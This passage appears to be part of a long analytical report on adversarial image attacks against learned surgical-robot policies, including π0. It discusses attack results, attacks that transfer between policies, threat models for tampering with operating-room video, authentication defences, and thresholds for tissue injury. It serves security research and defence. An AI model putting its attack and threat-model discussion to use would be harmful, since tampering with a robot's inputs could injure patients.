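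| Steering, photometric | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot failed in all 60 trials under the per-frame and photometric disruptive attacks. Chance can't plausibly explain that. If an attack had no effect, a split as extreme as nine successes in one set of ten trials and none in the other would occur about once in 8,000 experiments.

However, ten trials are too few to show that the success rate under attack is zero. The usual 95% confidence interval for zero successes in ten trials is 0 to about 31%. The results show that these attacks do severe damage, but a policy that fails three times in four could also have produced them.

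The fixed perturbation did much less. Under the disruptive version, ACT fell from nine successes to six and Diffusion Policy from nine to five, but with ten trials each, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Only π0 clearly got worse, falling from seven successes to none. The fixed perturbation is probably the easiest for an attacker to use, because it needs no computation during the operation, but it also has the weakest evidence of working against ACT and Diffusion Policy.

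Kalra and colleagues' fixed perturbations were far more destructive in simulation. The tasks, cameras and size of the perturbations all differed, so the comparison can't show whether physical robots are harder to attack this way. Jin and colleagues suggest that real sensor noise and the pretraining of their image-processing networks may have made their policies tolerant of random noise. The same factors could perhaps also reduce the effect of a weak fixed perturbation.

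In debridement, π0 was the only policy whose success fell to zero under the fixed disruptive perturbation, so its larger size and more varied training data gave it no visible protection in that task.

The clearest comparison for suturing is the fall in success under disruptive attack, which the next table gives in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of perturbation. The suturing figures are calculated from the debridement results and the averages for both tasks.

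| Policy | Debridement | Suturing | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 70 | 57 | 63 |
| Diffusion Policy | 73 | 60 | 67 |
| π0 | 70 | 43 | 57 |

Random noise had little effect on any of the policies in suturing either.

One figure here differs from the text of the study. Jin and colleagues write that disruptive attacks reduced π0's success by an average of 67%, the same as for Diffusion Policy, but their tables give about 57%. The revised version still has the mismatch. It doesn't change the result in any important way, but the tables are the better source for each policy's numbers.

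### What the 61% means

Across both tasks, all three policies and all six attacks, average success fell from about 72% with clean images to about 11%. The headline result, "an average 61% reduction in surgical subtask success rates", is this drop in percentage points. Reading it as a relative reduction understates the damage, because the policies lost about 85% of their original successes.

The average also combines attacks of very different strength, and no single attack in the debridement task had an effect close to it. The policies succeeded in 27 of 60 debridement trials under the fixed perturbation, but in only 3 of 120 under the per-frame and photometric perturbations.

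Jin and colleagues conclude that suturing is more vulnerable than debridement because a small error in direction can misalign the needle. Their results support this if the loss is measured as a proportion of the success rate without attacks, but not if it is measured in percentage points. Average success in debridement fell from 83% to 17% over all the attacks, a loss of 66 points, or about four-fifths. In suturing, the overall averages imply a fall from 60% to about 5%, a loss of about 55 points, or roughly nine-tenths. The point loss was smaller in suturing partly because its success rate was lower to begin with.

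The explanation is reasonable, and Kalra and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulation, where fitting a nut over a rod was much easier to disrupt than lifting a cube. But the suturing policies already failed four times in ten on unaltered images, so they had little margin for any disturbance, designed or not.

### Missed fragments and snapped needles

Some of the robot's failures were ordinary misses, in which the arm overshot or the jaws closed without a proper hold. In suturing, it could bring the needle to the phantom at a poor angle. The needle then hit the bottom surface or went through only one side of the wound, and sometimes it snapped.

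The study's main measure, the success rate, doesn't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. A gripper that closes on air beside the foam counts the same as one that breaks a needle inside the phantom, though a surgeon would care far more about the second.

The study's project page, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, has videos from the first version of the work. The clips of normal execution and of disruptive attacks run at four times real speed for ACT and π0 and at eight times for Diffusion Policy, so a movement that looks abrupt in them took four or eight times as long in the laboratory.

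### Would any change in lighting have done it?

Random noise is a good control for the fixed and per-frame perturbations, and the comparison shows that the design of the pattern mattered, not just the amount of change. In debridement, the noisy images scored 0.96 to 0.97 for similarity to the clean ones, about the same as the images with per-frame perturbations. Yet the policies succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with noise and in none with the disruptive per-frame perturbation.

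The photometric perturbation has no such control. The study's only non-adversarial control is random noise, which altered the images much less and in a different way. The right comparison would be a random change in brightness, contrast and gamma of about the same size. Part of the damage may come from lighting that was missing from the policies' demonstrations.

This affects what a hospital or manufacturer should worry about. If only a carefully designed lighting change breaks the policy, the problem is mainly security, and keeping attackers away from the video would solve most of it. If an arbitrary change of the same size also breaks it, the policy could fail without an attacker, for instance when someone adjusts a lamp. Jin and colleagues describe a vulnerability to perturbations that "mimic natural visual changes". Their data show that the adversarial perturbations are harmful, but not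 how harmful natural changes are.

One result from the same study suggests that the attack's design did matter. The attack network trained on debridement had only a limited effect when applied to suturing images. If any lighting change were enough, it should have worked there too. But the network may also have made weaker changes to images of a kind it had never processed, so this is weak evidence at most. Ten trials per policy with random lighting changes would test this with little effort.

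### How much steering was there?

When an attacker tries to steer the robot, for example by making its wrist bend further, a low success rate does not show that the attack worked, because the robot may have dropped the foam for some other reason. Jin and colleagues therefore also measured attack strength, which is how far the attack shifted the targeted joint in the chosen direction, as a percentage of the movement the policy would otherwise have made with that joint. A negative number means that the joint shifted the opposite way. These are the average shifts per step in debridement.

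| Steering attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Per-frame | 0.8% | −1.1% | −0.6% |
| Photometric | 4.6% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

The largest shift was 4.6%, and in suturing every shift was below 1%. The per-frame attack disrupted Diffusion Policy and π0 but did not steer them as intended. It moved the joint slightly in the wrong direction, and the robot failed in all 20 of those trials.

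There is no attack strength for random noise to compare these with, so the smallest values are hard to interpret. A shift of 0.7% might be just ordinary variation between runs. The photometric results are more convincing because all three are positive and clearly larger than the rest.

Jin and colleagues argue that these small shifts build up as the robot moves, and that steering "can amplify small actions into large unsafe actions". Some build-up is certain, but shifts this small can cause only a limited amount on their own. If each action is a small step and the attack makes every step 4.6% longer, a joint that should have travelled 50 mm travels 52.3 mm. At 1%, it travels 50.5 mm. The error grows as the joint moves, but stays at the same percentage of the intended movement. For it to grow much beyond that, the robot's unfamiliar position has to make the policy's later actions worse as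 well. That can happen with policies trained by imitation, but then the policy's own mistakes cause much of the error, and the attacker has little control over where they take the robot.

The project page has clips of successful steering, all made with the photometric perturbation. In debridement, the robot dragged the fragment across the wound in one clip and threw it onto the wound in another. In suturing, it pushed the needle too deep in one clip and not deep enough in another. The page labels the fixed perturbation "Ineffective" for steering and the per-frame one "Slow and ineffective". Both labels fairly match the numbers.

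These clips look like deliberate misdirection, but they are single examples, with no count of how often each outcome occurred. They also show that the same push on a joint can have different effects in different tasks. A positive push on the sliding joint, which moves the instrument in and out, left the needle too shallow in one clip and dragged the fragment along the wound in debridement. An attacker who wanted to cause a particular injury would have to know what shifting a joint does with a given tool, tissue and stage of the task.

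Jin and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the weak steering. The first is that the attack has to control both the direction and the size of the shift, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error, especially under a tight limit on the perturbation. The second is that the phantom resists the needle in suturing, whereas the wrist moves almost freely in debridement. Real tissue would also resist a needle.

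Steering can achieve more than these small shifts. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using a large image patch could direct non-surgical robots, mostly in simulation, to targets they chose in every setting tested. A patch that large would be much harder to hide from a surgeon looking at the same picture.

### Attacks made for another policy or another task

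A real attacker may not have the weights of the policy in use. Jin and colleagues tested a limited version of this situation on π0 in suturing. In one test they used attacks made with ACT's weights, and in a separate test they used attacks made from the debridement data. They left out the per-frame perturbation because the attacker computes it anew for each image and so has nothing to reuse.

The fixed perturbation transferred poorly in both tests. A photometric perturbation made for ACT still disrupted π0, but one made for a different task had only a limited effect. The researchers suggest that the attack network learns something about the training images that works against any policy trained on the same task.

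If so, keeping the weights secret offers limited protection when the training data are public. The attacker in the policy-to-policy test had the target's demonstrations and lacked only its weights, which is much easier than attacking an unknown system. Surgical datasets are increasingly open, though, so a real attacker might have this access. The evidence comes from one pair of policies, tested in one direction on one task.

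The two transfer settings they tested did not include the most worrying one. A hospital robot might run a policy of a well-known design, and an attacker could train their own copy of that design and use it to develop an attack. In simulation, Kalra and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred better between copies of the same design than between different designs. A fixed perturbation made on one copy of Diffusion Policy cut another copy's success to zero at moving a can and to 12% at fitting a nut, compared with 99% and 96% under random noise. The attack failed almost completely on the easier cube task. No comparable result exists for a surgical policy.

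### From the bench to an operation

The study's formal description refers to an endoscopic image, but the experiments used an external camera. An endoscope sits close to the tissue and carries its own light, so the brightness of the picture changes whenever it moves. Training on endoscope video would expose a policy to more of these changes, which might make it more resistant to a photometric attack. But the policy would also have to handle glare, smoke and blood, which might leave it closer to failure before any attack. The phantom trials can't show which effect would be larger.

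The researchers also appear to have trained only one policy of each type per task. The ten trials in a condition therefore show how results vary with the position of the foam or the needle, but not how they would vary if someone trained the same policy again. Variation between training runs can be large. When Kalra and colleagues repeated their attack on Diffusion Policy's cube-lifting with three random seeds and 50 trials for each, the average success rate was 47% with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Chance within each set of 50 trials would produce a standard deviation of only about 7 points. A surgical policy trained a second time might be noticeably more or less resistant to attack than the one Jin and colleagues tested.

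Operators could also step in during a trial. Jin and colleagues mention this as one reason trial lengths varied, and it is why they report attack strength as a percentage rather than a distance. Intervening is sensible laboratory practice, but it means the recorded movements don't always show how far the arm would have gone on its own.

The study recorded task success, the shift in the targeted joint, how similar the images looked and how long each attack took to compute, but it did not measure tissue injury. The opening figure, which suggests injury most strongly, shows a gripper suddenly retracting during suturing and deforming a piece of pig liver, with "potential scarring" in the caption. The revised version labels the figure a conceptual illustration. It is not a result from the 620 trials and should not count as evidence from animal tissue.

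## Who could tamper with the video of an operation?

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues assumed an attacker who can already alter the video and knows the policy's weights. A real attacker would have to gain access to the video, obtain the weights, and find an operation in which a learned policy is moving the instruments. Learned policies are not yet deployed clinically, so this attack would not work on ordinary operations. The evidence on who could carry it out comes from robots that people steer and from break-ins at companies that make medical equipment.

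### What an attacker would need

The attacker has to change the images somewhere between the camera and the policy. Between those points, the video has to split into one copy for the surgeon's screen and another for the policy. An attacker who alters the video before the split changes both copies, so the change has to be subtle enough that the surgeon doesn't notice it. Jin and colleagues studied this situation. If the attacker alters only the policy's copy after the split, the surgeon's picture stays normal and the change can be crude. Tests that allow only subtle perturbations don't cover that case. But a person with that much control over the policy's computer could probably alter its commands directly, and would have little reason to alter the images.

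An attacker's next obstacle is knowledge of the policy. Jin and colleagues call their study "theoretical" because they had the policy's weights, and they defend the assumption that an attacker would too by pointing to the trend towards openly released policies. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep its weights secret, but if the policy runs on the robot itself, every hospital that buys the robot receives a copy.

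Attackers can sometimes succeed without access to a model's weights, as Yang and colleagues did with their printed ball. But their attack took about a week of querying each model, and few people could query a hospital's robot for that long without being questioned.

Under augmented dexterity, the surgeon hands over single subtasks, so a policy might control the arms for only a few minutes of a long operation. An attacker who has to time the tampering to those minutes would find this harder than one who uses a fixed perturbation, which could stay in place for the whole operation and would do little until the policy took over.

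### One room or two cities

When the console and the robot are in the same room, the video can travel over a short cable. To alter the video, an attacker would have to reach the equipment or control a computer connected to it. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, expected staff to strictly monitor physical access to the surgeon's console and the robot. They considered the link between the two a more likely target, especially where its last stretch is wireless.

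Telesurgery makes that link longer. Jin and colleagues recount that in 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Surgeons have since operated remotely on the prostate, the stomach and the arteries of the heart. Leased lines are too expensive to use widely and unavailable in many rural areas, so recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fibre, which are shared with other users. In *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, Kelly (2026) describes device companies preparing for a time when many more patients could have such operations, often with the surgeon hundreds of miles away.

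Whether this exposes a learned policy depends on where the policy runs. If it runs on a computer beside the patient, it can read the camera through a local cable, and tampering with the long-distance video would mislead only the surgeon, which is still dangerous because the surgeon is supposed to be supervising. If the policy runs at the surgeon's end or on a remote server, the images it acts on must cross the network first. Large models such as π0 need powerful hardware, so a developer might be tempted to run them on a server.

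Autonomy can remove a point of attack. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) describes two links where an attacker can alter a surgeon's commands, one between the console and the control computer and the other between that computer and the robot. When the robot works autonomously, only the second link carries commands.

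### The RAVEN II experiments

Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington tested attacks on the RAVEN II, a two-armed research robot that twelve universities were using at the time. Twenty engineering students used it to move rubber blocks on a pegboard, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons. The experiment involved no real or artificial tissue and no learned policy.

Bonaci and colleagues sorted attacks by what happens to the surgeon's intentions. An attacker can alter the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot, take over the robot and ignore the surgeon, or alter the feedback so that the surgeon unknowingly makes a harmful movement. Tampering with video belongs to the last group. The researchers didn't test it, but they expected it to be harder to carry out, because a robot sends back so much data, and also harder to notice.

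They did test the other two. Random delays of up to 0.7 seconds raised the average task time from 46 seconds to about 310 for the three people whose times they list. When the researchers altered the commands, for instance by reversing the arms' movements, most participants noticed. All five whose ratings they report still finished the task and adapted within about a second and a half, even when both arms were fully reversed. Combinations of changes caused more trouble, including dropped blocks and emergency stops.

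A learned policy could not be expected to adapt to altered video in that way, because it would be using the same false images to correct its movements.

The takeover worked because the robot accepted valid commands from any source. The attackers could also trigger its emergency stop repeatedly, which would make an operation impossible. Bonaci and colleagues described the missing check as almost certainly an oversight in development and easy to fix. The study therefore shows what an attacker can do to a robot that does not authenticate its commands, but it gives little evidence of how easily the same person could get into a commercial system.

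### From commands to feedback

Later research moved from the network to the robot's control software. According to Zhang and colleagues, one group showed that an attacker could change the signals to the motors after the software had run its safety checks. That group also built a detector that uses a model of the motors to predict the movement each command would cause, and raises an alarm if that movement is too large.

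Such a detector checks commands, so it misses tampering with the data the robot sends back. Zhang and colleagues studied this gap by adding false joint positions and commands to recordings from a physical RAVEN II. A sudden shift was noticeable even when it displaced the instrument by much less than 1 mm, but the same displacement could go unnoticed if the attacker introduced it gradually.

They did not study video, but altered video poses a similar problem. A policy that acts on an altered image still sends its commands from the right computer, in the right format and with valid credentials. A check on a command's source would therefore pass it, and a check on the size of the commanded movement would catch only an abrupt one.

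Changes in commercial products are harder to trace than changes in research. Intuitive (2026) said in a March statement that the networks behind its da Vinci robots are separate from its business network and that the robots have their own security protocols. The statement gives no details of how the video inside a da Vinci is protected.

### What encryption and signatures can protect

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the video, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. With a digital signature, the camera would attach to each frame a code that only a holder of its secret key can produce, and the computer running the policy would reject any frame whose code didn't match. The code would also need to cover the time or frame number, or an attacker could replay old frames.

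Bonaci and colleagues recommended authenticating all messages as a minimum for any robot on a public network. They noted that this is easier in telesurgery because staff at both ends can exchange a secret by telephone. In their test, encryption added no noticeable load to an ordinary processor and used about 3 MB of extra memory. But they warned that encrypting and authenticating the video feedback would probably slow it unacceptably.

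That doubt is probably outdated. Encrypted video calls are now routine, and many processors have built-in instructions for encryption. The policy also needs much less data than the surgeon. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 kB, so thirty images a second come to 4.5 MB, a light load for a modern computer.

A signature covers the exact numbers that make up a frame, so shrinking or compressing the frame invalidates it. The system therefore has to check the signature before processing the frame, and whatever does the processing has to be trustworthy.

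Some problems are outside the reach of any signature:

- **A change in the scene.** If someone places a printed patch in view or adjusts a lamp, the camera will correctly sign an accurate picture of it.
- **A compromised camera or computer.** An attacker who controls the device that holds the key can sign false images, and one who controls the policy's computer can alter them after the check.
- **Natural variation.** Smoke, blood and glare arrive with valid signatures.

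Authentic data can still be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' recordings, the reported position of one RAVEN II joint drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position during six hours of work with a 500 g load. The error came from wear and stretching in the cables that move the joint, not from an attacker.

Authentication also doesn't prevent someone who controls part of the network from delaying or blocking the video, though the surgeon would probably notice a frozen picture.

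### Suppliers and software updates

An attacker could also go through the manufacturer. In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) treat reprogramming the robot as a separate kind of attack from altering its instructions or taking over its controls. They argue that remotely controlled surgical robots need a network connection for software updates, among other things, and that the connection exposes them to attack. But Stryker, an American device maker, states that its Mako robot for joint replacement is not a connected device.

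Tampering with a live operation affects one patient and has to work at the right moment, whereas a malicious update could reach many hospitals and stay inactive until later. The update could also replace the policy or alter its commands, so the attacker would not need adversarial images. The usual protection is to have the robot accept only updates that the manufacturer has signed, but this fails if the attacker controls the signing process.

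A break-in at a supplier could also make tampering with video easier. An intruder who stole a policy's weights would have the knowledge needed for a white-box attack, even if they had never touched a robot.

### Break-ins at manufacturers in 2026

As of early October 2026, no case of anyone interfering with a surgical robot during an operation on a patient has been publicly confirmed. But security incidents at medical device companies are common. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) counted at least ten such companies attacked in 2026 by early September.

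Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, disclosed in March that an intruder had used an employee's access, obtained by phishing, to get into its internal business applications. The stolen information, by the company's account, included customers' business and contact details and data on employees and the company. Intuitive stated that none of it came from the da Vinci or from Ion, its other robotic system, and that both continued to work safely. It did not mention software or model weights among what was taken.

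The attack on Stryker the same month did more damage. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) dates it to 11 March and reports that it disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping but did not affect the company's products. Delays in shipping personalised implants forced hospitals to reschedule some operations, although the attack is not reported to have reached any surgical device. According to Reuters' *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg News reports*, an Iranian-linked group called Handala claimed responsibility.

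Early statements about such incidents deserve some caution. Stryker first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March it disclosed that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide. An outside security firm found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' systems.

Even an unaffected device can become hard to use if hospitals don't trust it. Lyngaas (2026), in *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker*, reported that hospitals were considering whether to disconnect Stryker equipment. Maryland's emergency services agency told hospitals that a Stryker system for sending heart recordings from ambulances was down in most of the state. Stryker said the system had worked throughout and that some users had paused it as a precaution.

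Two incidents in August also centred on company systems. DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations* describes delays to orders and shipping. Kelly's *Cook Medical discloses cyber incident stemming from a scam* (2026) reports that an outsider got into some of Cook Medical's systems but that the company found no evidence of stolen sensitive data.

### How likely is this particular attack?

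Most people who want to harm a hospital have easier options than tampering with the video of an operation. The Stryker attack caused operations to be postponed, and it required no knowledge of robotics. An attacker who could alter the video could also cut it off, and one who could send commands to the robot would not need to mislead the learned policy that controls it.

An attacker would choose adversarial images mainly to avoid detection. If a slightly altered picture makes a robot miss its grasp, the failure looks like an ordinary mistake, and learned policies make plenty of those without interference. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja note that investigators often struggle to identify who is behind a cyberattack. Here they might not realise that an attack had happened. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for ransomware, where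 victims receive a ransom demand. It also provides no evidence about attacks on learned policies, because hospitals don't yet use them.

The attack seems unlikely for now, but it would become more plausible if a remote server ran a policy built on openly released weights and received unauthenticated video over a shared network. A closed policy on a computer beside the patient would be a much harder target. Saving the exact images the policy received, along with a separate recording from the camera, would help investigators tell tampering from an ordinary mistake, provided the attacker couldn't alter both.

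## Which failures would harm a patient?

It makes little difference to the patient whether the policy's error came from an attacker, a smear of blood or a gap in the training data. An error in the image causes harm only if it changes the robot's movement, the changed movement damages tissue, and nobody corrects it in time. Many errors don't meet all these conditions. An arm that swings 10 mm off course in open space does no damage, but the same swing with a grasper closed on the bowel may tear it.

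A few millimetres can matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a robot holds back a piece of tissue with a pull of 2 newtons (N), about the weight of a 200 g object, and each extra millimetre of stretch adds 0.5 N. If an altered image makes the policy pull 5 mm too far, the force rises to 4.5 N. *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)*, a trial of training for robotic suturing, treats 4 N as the threshold for potential tissue damage. The same 5 mm would be harmless in slacker tissue, but a policy that works from images and joint readings cannot measure the difference directly.

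The harm also depends on how the robot's movement goes wrong. In the phantom tests, Jin and colleagues found that ACT and π0 tended to overshoot abruptly under attack, while Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly and its errors built up. An abrupt overshoot is worse for tissue already in the instrument's jaws, but a slow drift is easier to miss.

### Seven failures and their consequences

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm system on twenty kinds of failure, in simulation and on a physical dVRK. They grouped the failures by mechanism: lost grasps, objects in the wrong position, disturbances of the scene, and faults in sensing or movement. This grouping helps an engineer find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't show how badly the failure would harm a patient.

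The next table sorts failures by their effect on the patient. The entries are based on clinical reasoning, not test results, and the right response in a real operation would depend on the anatomy.

| Failure | Possible harm | Can the surgeon undo it? | How visible is it? | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden retraction while gripping tissue | Tearing, bleeding, a hole in the bowel | Often repairable, but may scar | The jerk is obvious; a small tear may not be | Stop pulling, ease the tension, inspect before letting go |
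| Needle driven too deep | Puncture of a vessel, duct or bowel behind the target | The needle can come out, but the puncture remains | Poor, because tissue hides the tip | Hold still; the surgeon backs the needle out along its curve and checks for leaks |
| Broken or lost needle | A sharp fragment left in the body, a longer operation | Usually, if the team finds every piece | The break may be obvious, the fragment hard to find | Stop, keep the camera on the spot, retrieve and count the pieces |
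| Dropped infected fragment | Contamination of clean tissue | Usually, if someone notices | Good until it slips behind an organ | Keep it in view, remove it, wash the area |
| Cutting or heating the wrong structure | Heavy bleeding, bile leak, dead tissue, major repair surgery | No; repair is the best outcome | Bleeding shows at once; a burn or a cut duct may not | Switch off the energy, control bleeding, identify the structure before cutting anything else |
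| Loss of the camera view | None by itself, but any blind movement could cause the injuries above | Yes | A black screen is obvious; a frozen picture of a still scene is not | Stop new movements, switch off the energy, restore the view |
| Policy freezes | None in free space; otherwise prolonged pressure or continued bleeding | Usually, if someone takes over quickly | At first it looks like a normal pause | The surgeon takes control from the current position |

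A failure's seriousness is hard to judge from how dramatic it looks. Everyone notices a snapped needle, and the team can usually recover it, but a clean cut through the wrong duct can seriously injure the patient while looking exactly like a successful step.

### Finished tasks and damaged tissue

A robot can fail at its task without hurting anyone, as when the gripper missed the foam in Jin and colleagues' trials. It can also harm a patient while completing a stitch by dragging the needle sideways through the tissue, even if the needle enters and leaves at the right points.

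The ROSIM trial shows how much a finished stitch can hide. Its novices practised joining a bile duct to the small intestine with a robot, and the researchers recorded the force they applied. In the second exam, the group that had started on a simulator exceeded 4 N more often. But the group that had started on a suture pad had the highest single reading, 151.9 N, compared with 20.1 N for the simulator group. Which group was gentler depends on whether one counts the small excesses or the worst one. (A reading of 151.9 N could also be a brief spike in the sensor.)

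Ranking attacks by how much they lower the success rate can therefore misjudge which are most dangerous. An attack that makes every grasp miss reduces success to zero but might injure nobody. If an attack left success at 90% but made the robot pull slightly too hard on every stitch, it would look almost harmless. This is why the 61-point drop in success rate in Jin and colleagues' trials can't be converted into an injury rate. It would help to record peak force, time above a force limit, and contact with tissue the robot should avoid. A force sensor under a phantom could measure the first two.

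### How much force does damage?

Researchers have measured the forces that injure tissue, but their results vary widely. In *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery* (2018), Barrie, Russell and colleagues squeezed the colon of one live pig with a sensor-equipped grasper. They aimed for five forces between 10 and 70 N, held for 5, 30 or 60 seconds, and then compared the grasped muscle with ungrasped muscle under a microscope.

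Grasping at 50 N or more significantly changed both muscle layers, even after 5 seconds. At 20 N, one layer changed significantly after 30 and 60 seconds but not after 5. Barrie and colleagues also added up the force over the duration of each grasp. With one exception, the significant changes occurred at totals above 300 newton-seconds, which a steady 10 N would reach in 30 seconds.

Those thresholds are rough, partly because a person squeezed the handle. The 30-second grasp meant to reach 20 N peaked at about 46 N. The exception was one of the gentlest grasps, 10 N for 5 seconds. Barrie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which large bowel perforated at an average of 13.5 N, well below forces that only altered the muscle in their own pig.

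Differences between instruments may explain part of this, because damage depends on pressure as well as force. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* cites a study that used a cutoff of 240 kilopascals for liver. If the pressure were even across the jaw, a grasper would reach that cutoff at about 8 N with the jaw that Barrie and colleagues used, which has an area of about 33 mm², and at about 2 N with a jaw a quarter the size. The pressure isn't even, though, and it rises at the tip when a grasper pulls tissue at a sharp angle.

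*Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces* cites bench tests on the gallbladder in which toothed or otherwise traumatic graspers usually damaged the tissue above about 23 N. Gentler graspers slipped at about 11.5 N. Slipping protects the tissue, but it would probably count as a failed grasp for a policy trained to finish its task.

Typical forces also differ between operations. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies. According to the summary in *Surgeons' Perceptions on the Utility of a Conceptual Novel Force Sensor*, average forces ranged from 0.04 N in eye surgery to 9.79 N in urology, with 4.67 N in general surgery. These are forces people applied while operating, not damage limits, but they vary too much for a single force limit to be safe for every robot.

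Even within one operation, a force limit set close to the average would interrupt ordinary work. In *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy is superior to laparoscopic cholecystectomy in the initial training*, novices used a robot to remove gallbladders from pig organs. The mean force during contact was 1.8 N, but the mean peak was 10.7 N.

### When stopping does harm

Freezing a robot that moves strangely works well when its instruments are in free space, but it can injure the patient when a curved needle is halfway through tissue. The stiff arm holds the needle still while the patient's breathing moves the tissue around it, which can enlarge the hole. Pulling the needle straight back could also tear the tissue, so somebody has to guide it out along its curve or finish the stitch.

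Bleeding is even harder to handle, because the right action depends on what the instrument is doing. A grasper that is squeezing a bleeding artery shut should stay closed. If the robot has just cut the artery and stops in front of it, the patient keeps bleeding and the arm is in the surgeon's way. A rule that opens the jaws whenever an alarm sounds would help in some cases and cause a haemorrhage in others.

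Stopping can also turn a short grasp into a long one. Barrie and colleagues found no significant change in either muscle layer after 5 seconds at 20 N, but they did find one after a minute. A robot that freezes while gripping bowel could hold it long enough to cause such a change. The evidence on duration is mixed, though. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* describes an experiment that found no link between the duration of a grasp and the damage it did.

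A designer therefore has to define "stop" separately for each stage of a task. Stopping might mean holding still with the energy off, easing the tension, or handing over control with the needle still in the jaws.

### Mistaking the bile duct for the cystic duct

During gallbladder removal, a surgeon can mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it, a well-documented visual error that causes serious injury. The common bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic duct, which the surgeon is meant to cut, is a side branch that leads to the gallbladder. Cutting the common bile duct can cause bile to leak into the abdomen or back up into the liver. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) lists sepsis, scarred ducts, repeated procedures, liver damage and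 a higher risk of death among the consequences.

Cosma and colleagues cite a study of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon misread the anatomy and then operated competently on the wrong structure. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, discussing the same study, adds that surgeons didn't correct course even when they noticed irregularities. A surgeon supervising a learned policy may therefore fail to catch its mistakes if both rely on the same misleading view, even if no one has tampered with it.

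To prevent it, surgeons use a check called the critical view of safety, which Steven Strasberg introduced in 1995. Before cutting anything, the surgeon:

- clears the tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the ducts,
- separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and
- confirms that two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The two structures seen entering the gallbladder should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Once the critical view of safety is complete, choosing the wrong tube is much less likely. The dissection that produces this view is the dangerous part, and people had already done it in the specimens used to train SRT-H.

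The evidence that the critical view of safety prevents injuries is weaker than its wide use suggests. In *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, an Italian study of 604 patients, surgeons had not used it in 54.6% of the operations with a duct injury or bleeding, compared with 25.8% of the rest. But only eleven patients had these complications, and scarring could both prevent the view and make injury more likely. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, stress that difficult anatomy or disease can make the view unachievable. The surgeon then has to recognise this and switch to another plan, and a policy trained only on clear anatomy would have no examples of that decision to learn from.

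*Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* pooled published results and found major bile duct injury in 0.28% of 170,059 patients. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a higher rate for emergency operations (0.3%) than for planned ones (0.1%). To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate was below 0.28%, a developer would need about 1,070 consecutive operations without a major injury, and SRT-H has been tested on only eight gallbladders, all from dead pigs.

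Bile duct injuries that need surgical repair have been more common after gallbladder removal with surgeon-controlled robots than after ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared about 25,000 robotic operations with a million laparoscopic ones. Within a year, 0.7% of patients in the robotic group needed surgery to repair a duct injury, compared with 0.2% in the laparoscopic group.

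Inexperience may account for much of the gap. According to *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten of these operations with a robot, and they would need to do 300 to 450 to match the laparoscopic injury rate. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* raises the possibility that the robotic patients were harder cases. But in the learning-curve data, a smaller share of the robotic patients had an acutely inflamed gallbladder (78%, compared with 88%), which suggests their cases were easier. The gap also matters for imitation learning, because a policy trained on recordings from beginners would learn to operate as they do.

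Jin and colleagues didn't test a cutting task, so their trials can't show whether an altered image would make a policy cut the wrong duct. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on software meant to help surgeons recognise the anatomy, and none showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

### Fourteen years of accident reports

The FDA collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, extracted 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Surgeons steered the instruments in these operations, so the reports are not direct evidence about learned policies, but they show what happens when an instrument breaks or moves unexpectedly, or when the video feed is lost.

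| Malfunction | Reports | Classed as injury | Classed as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing, charring or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |

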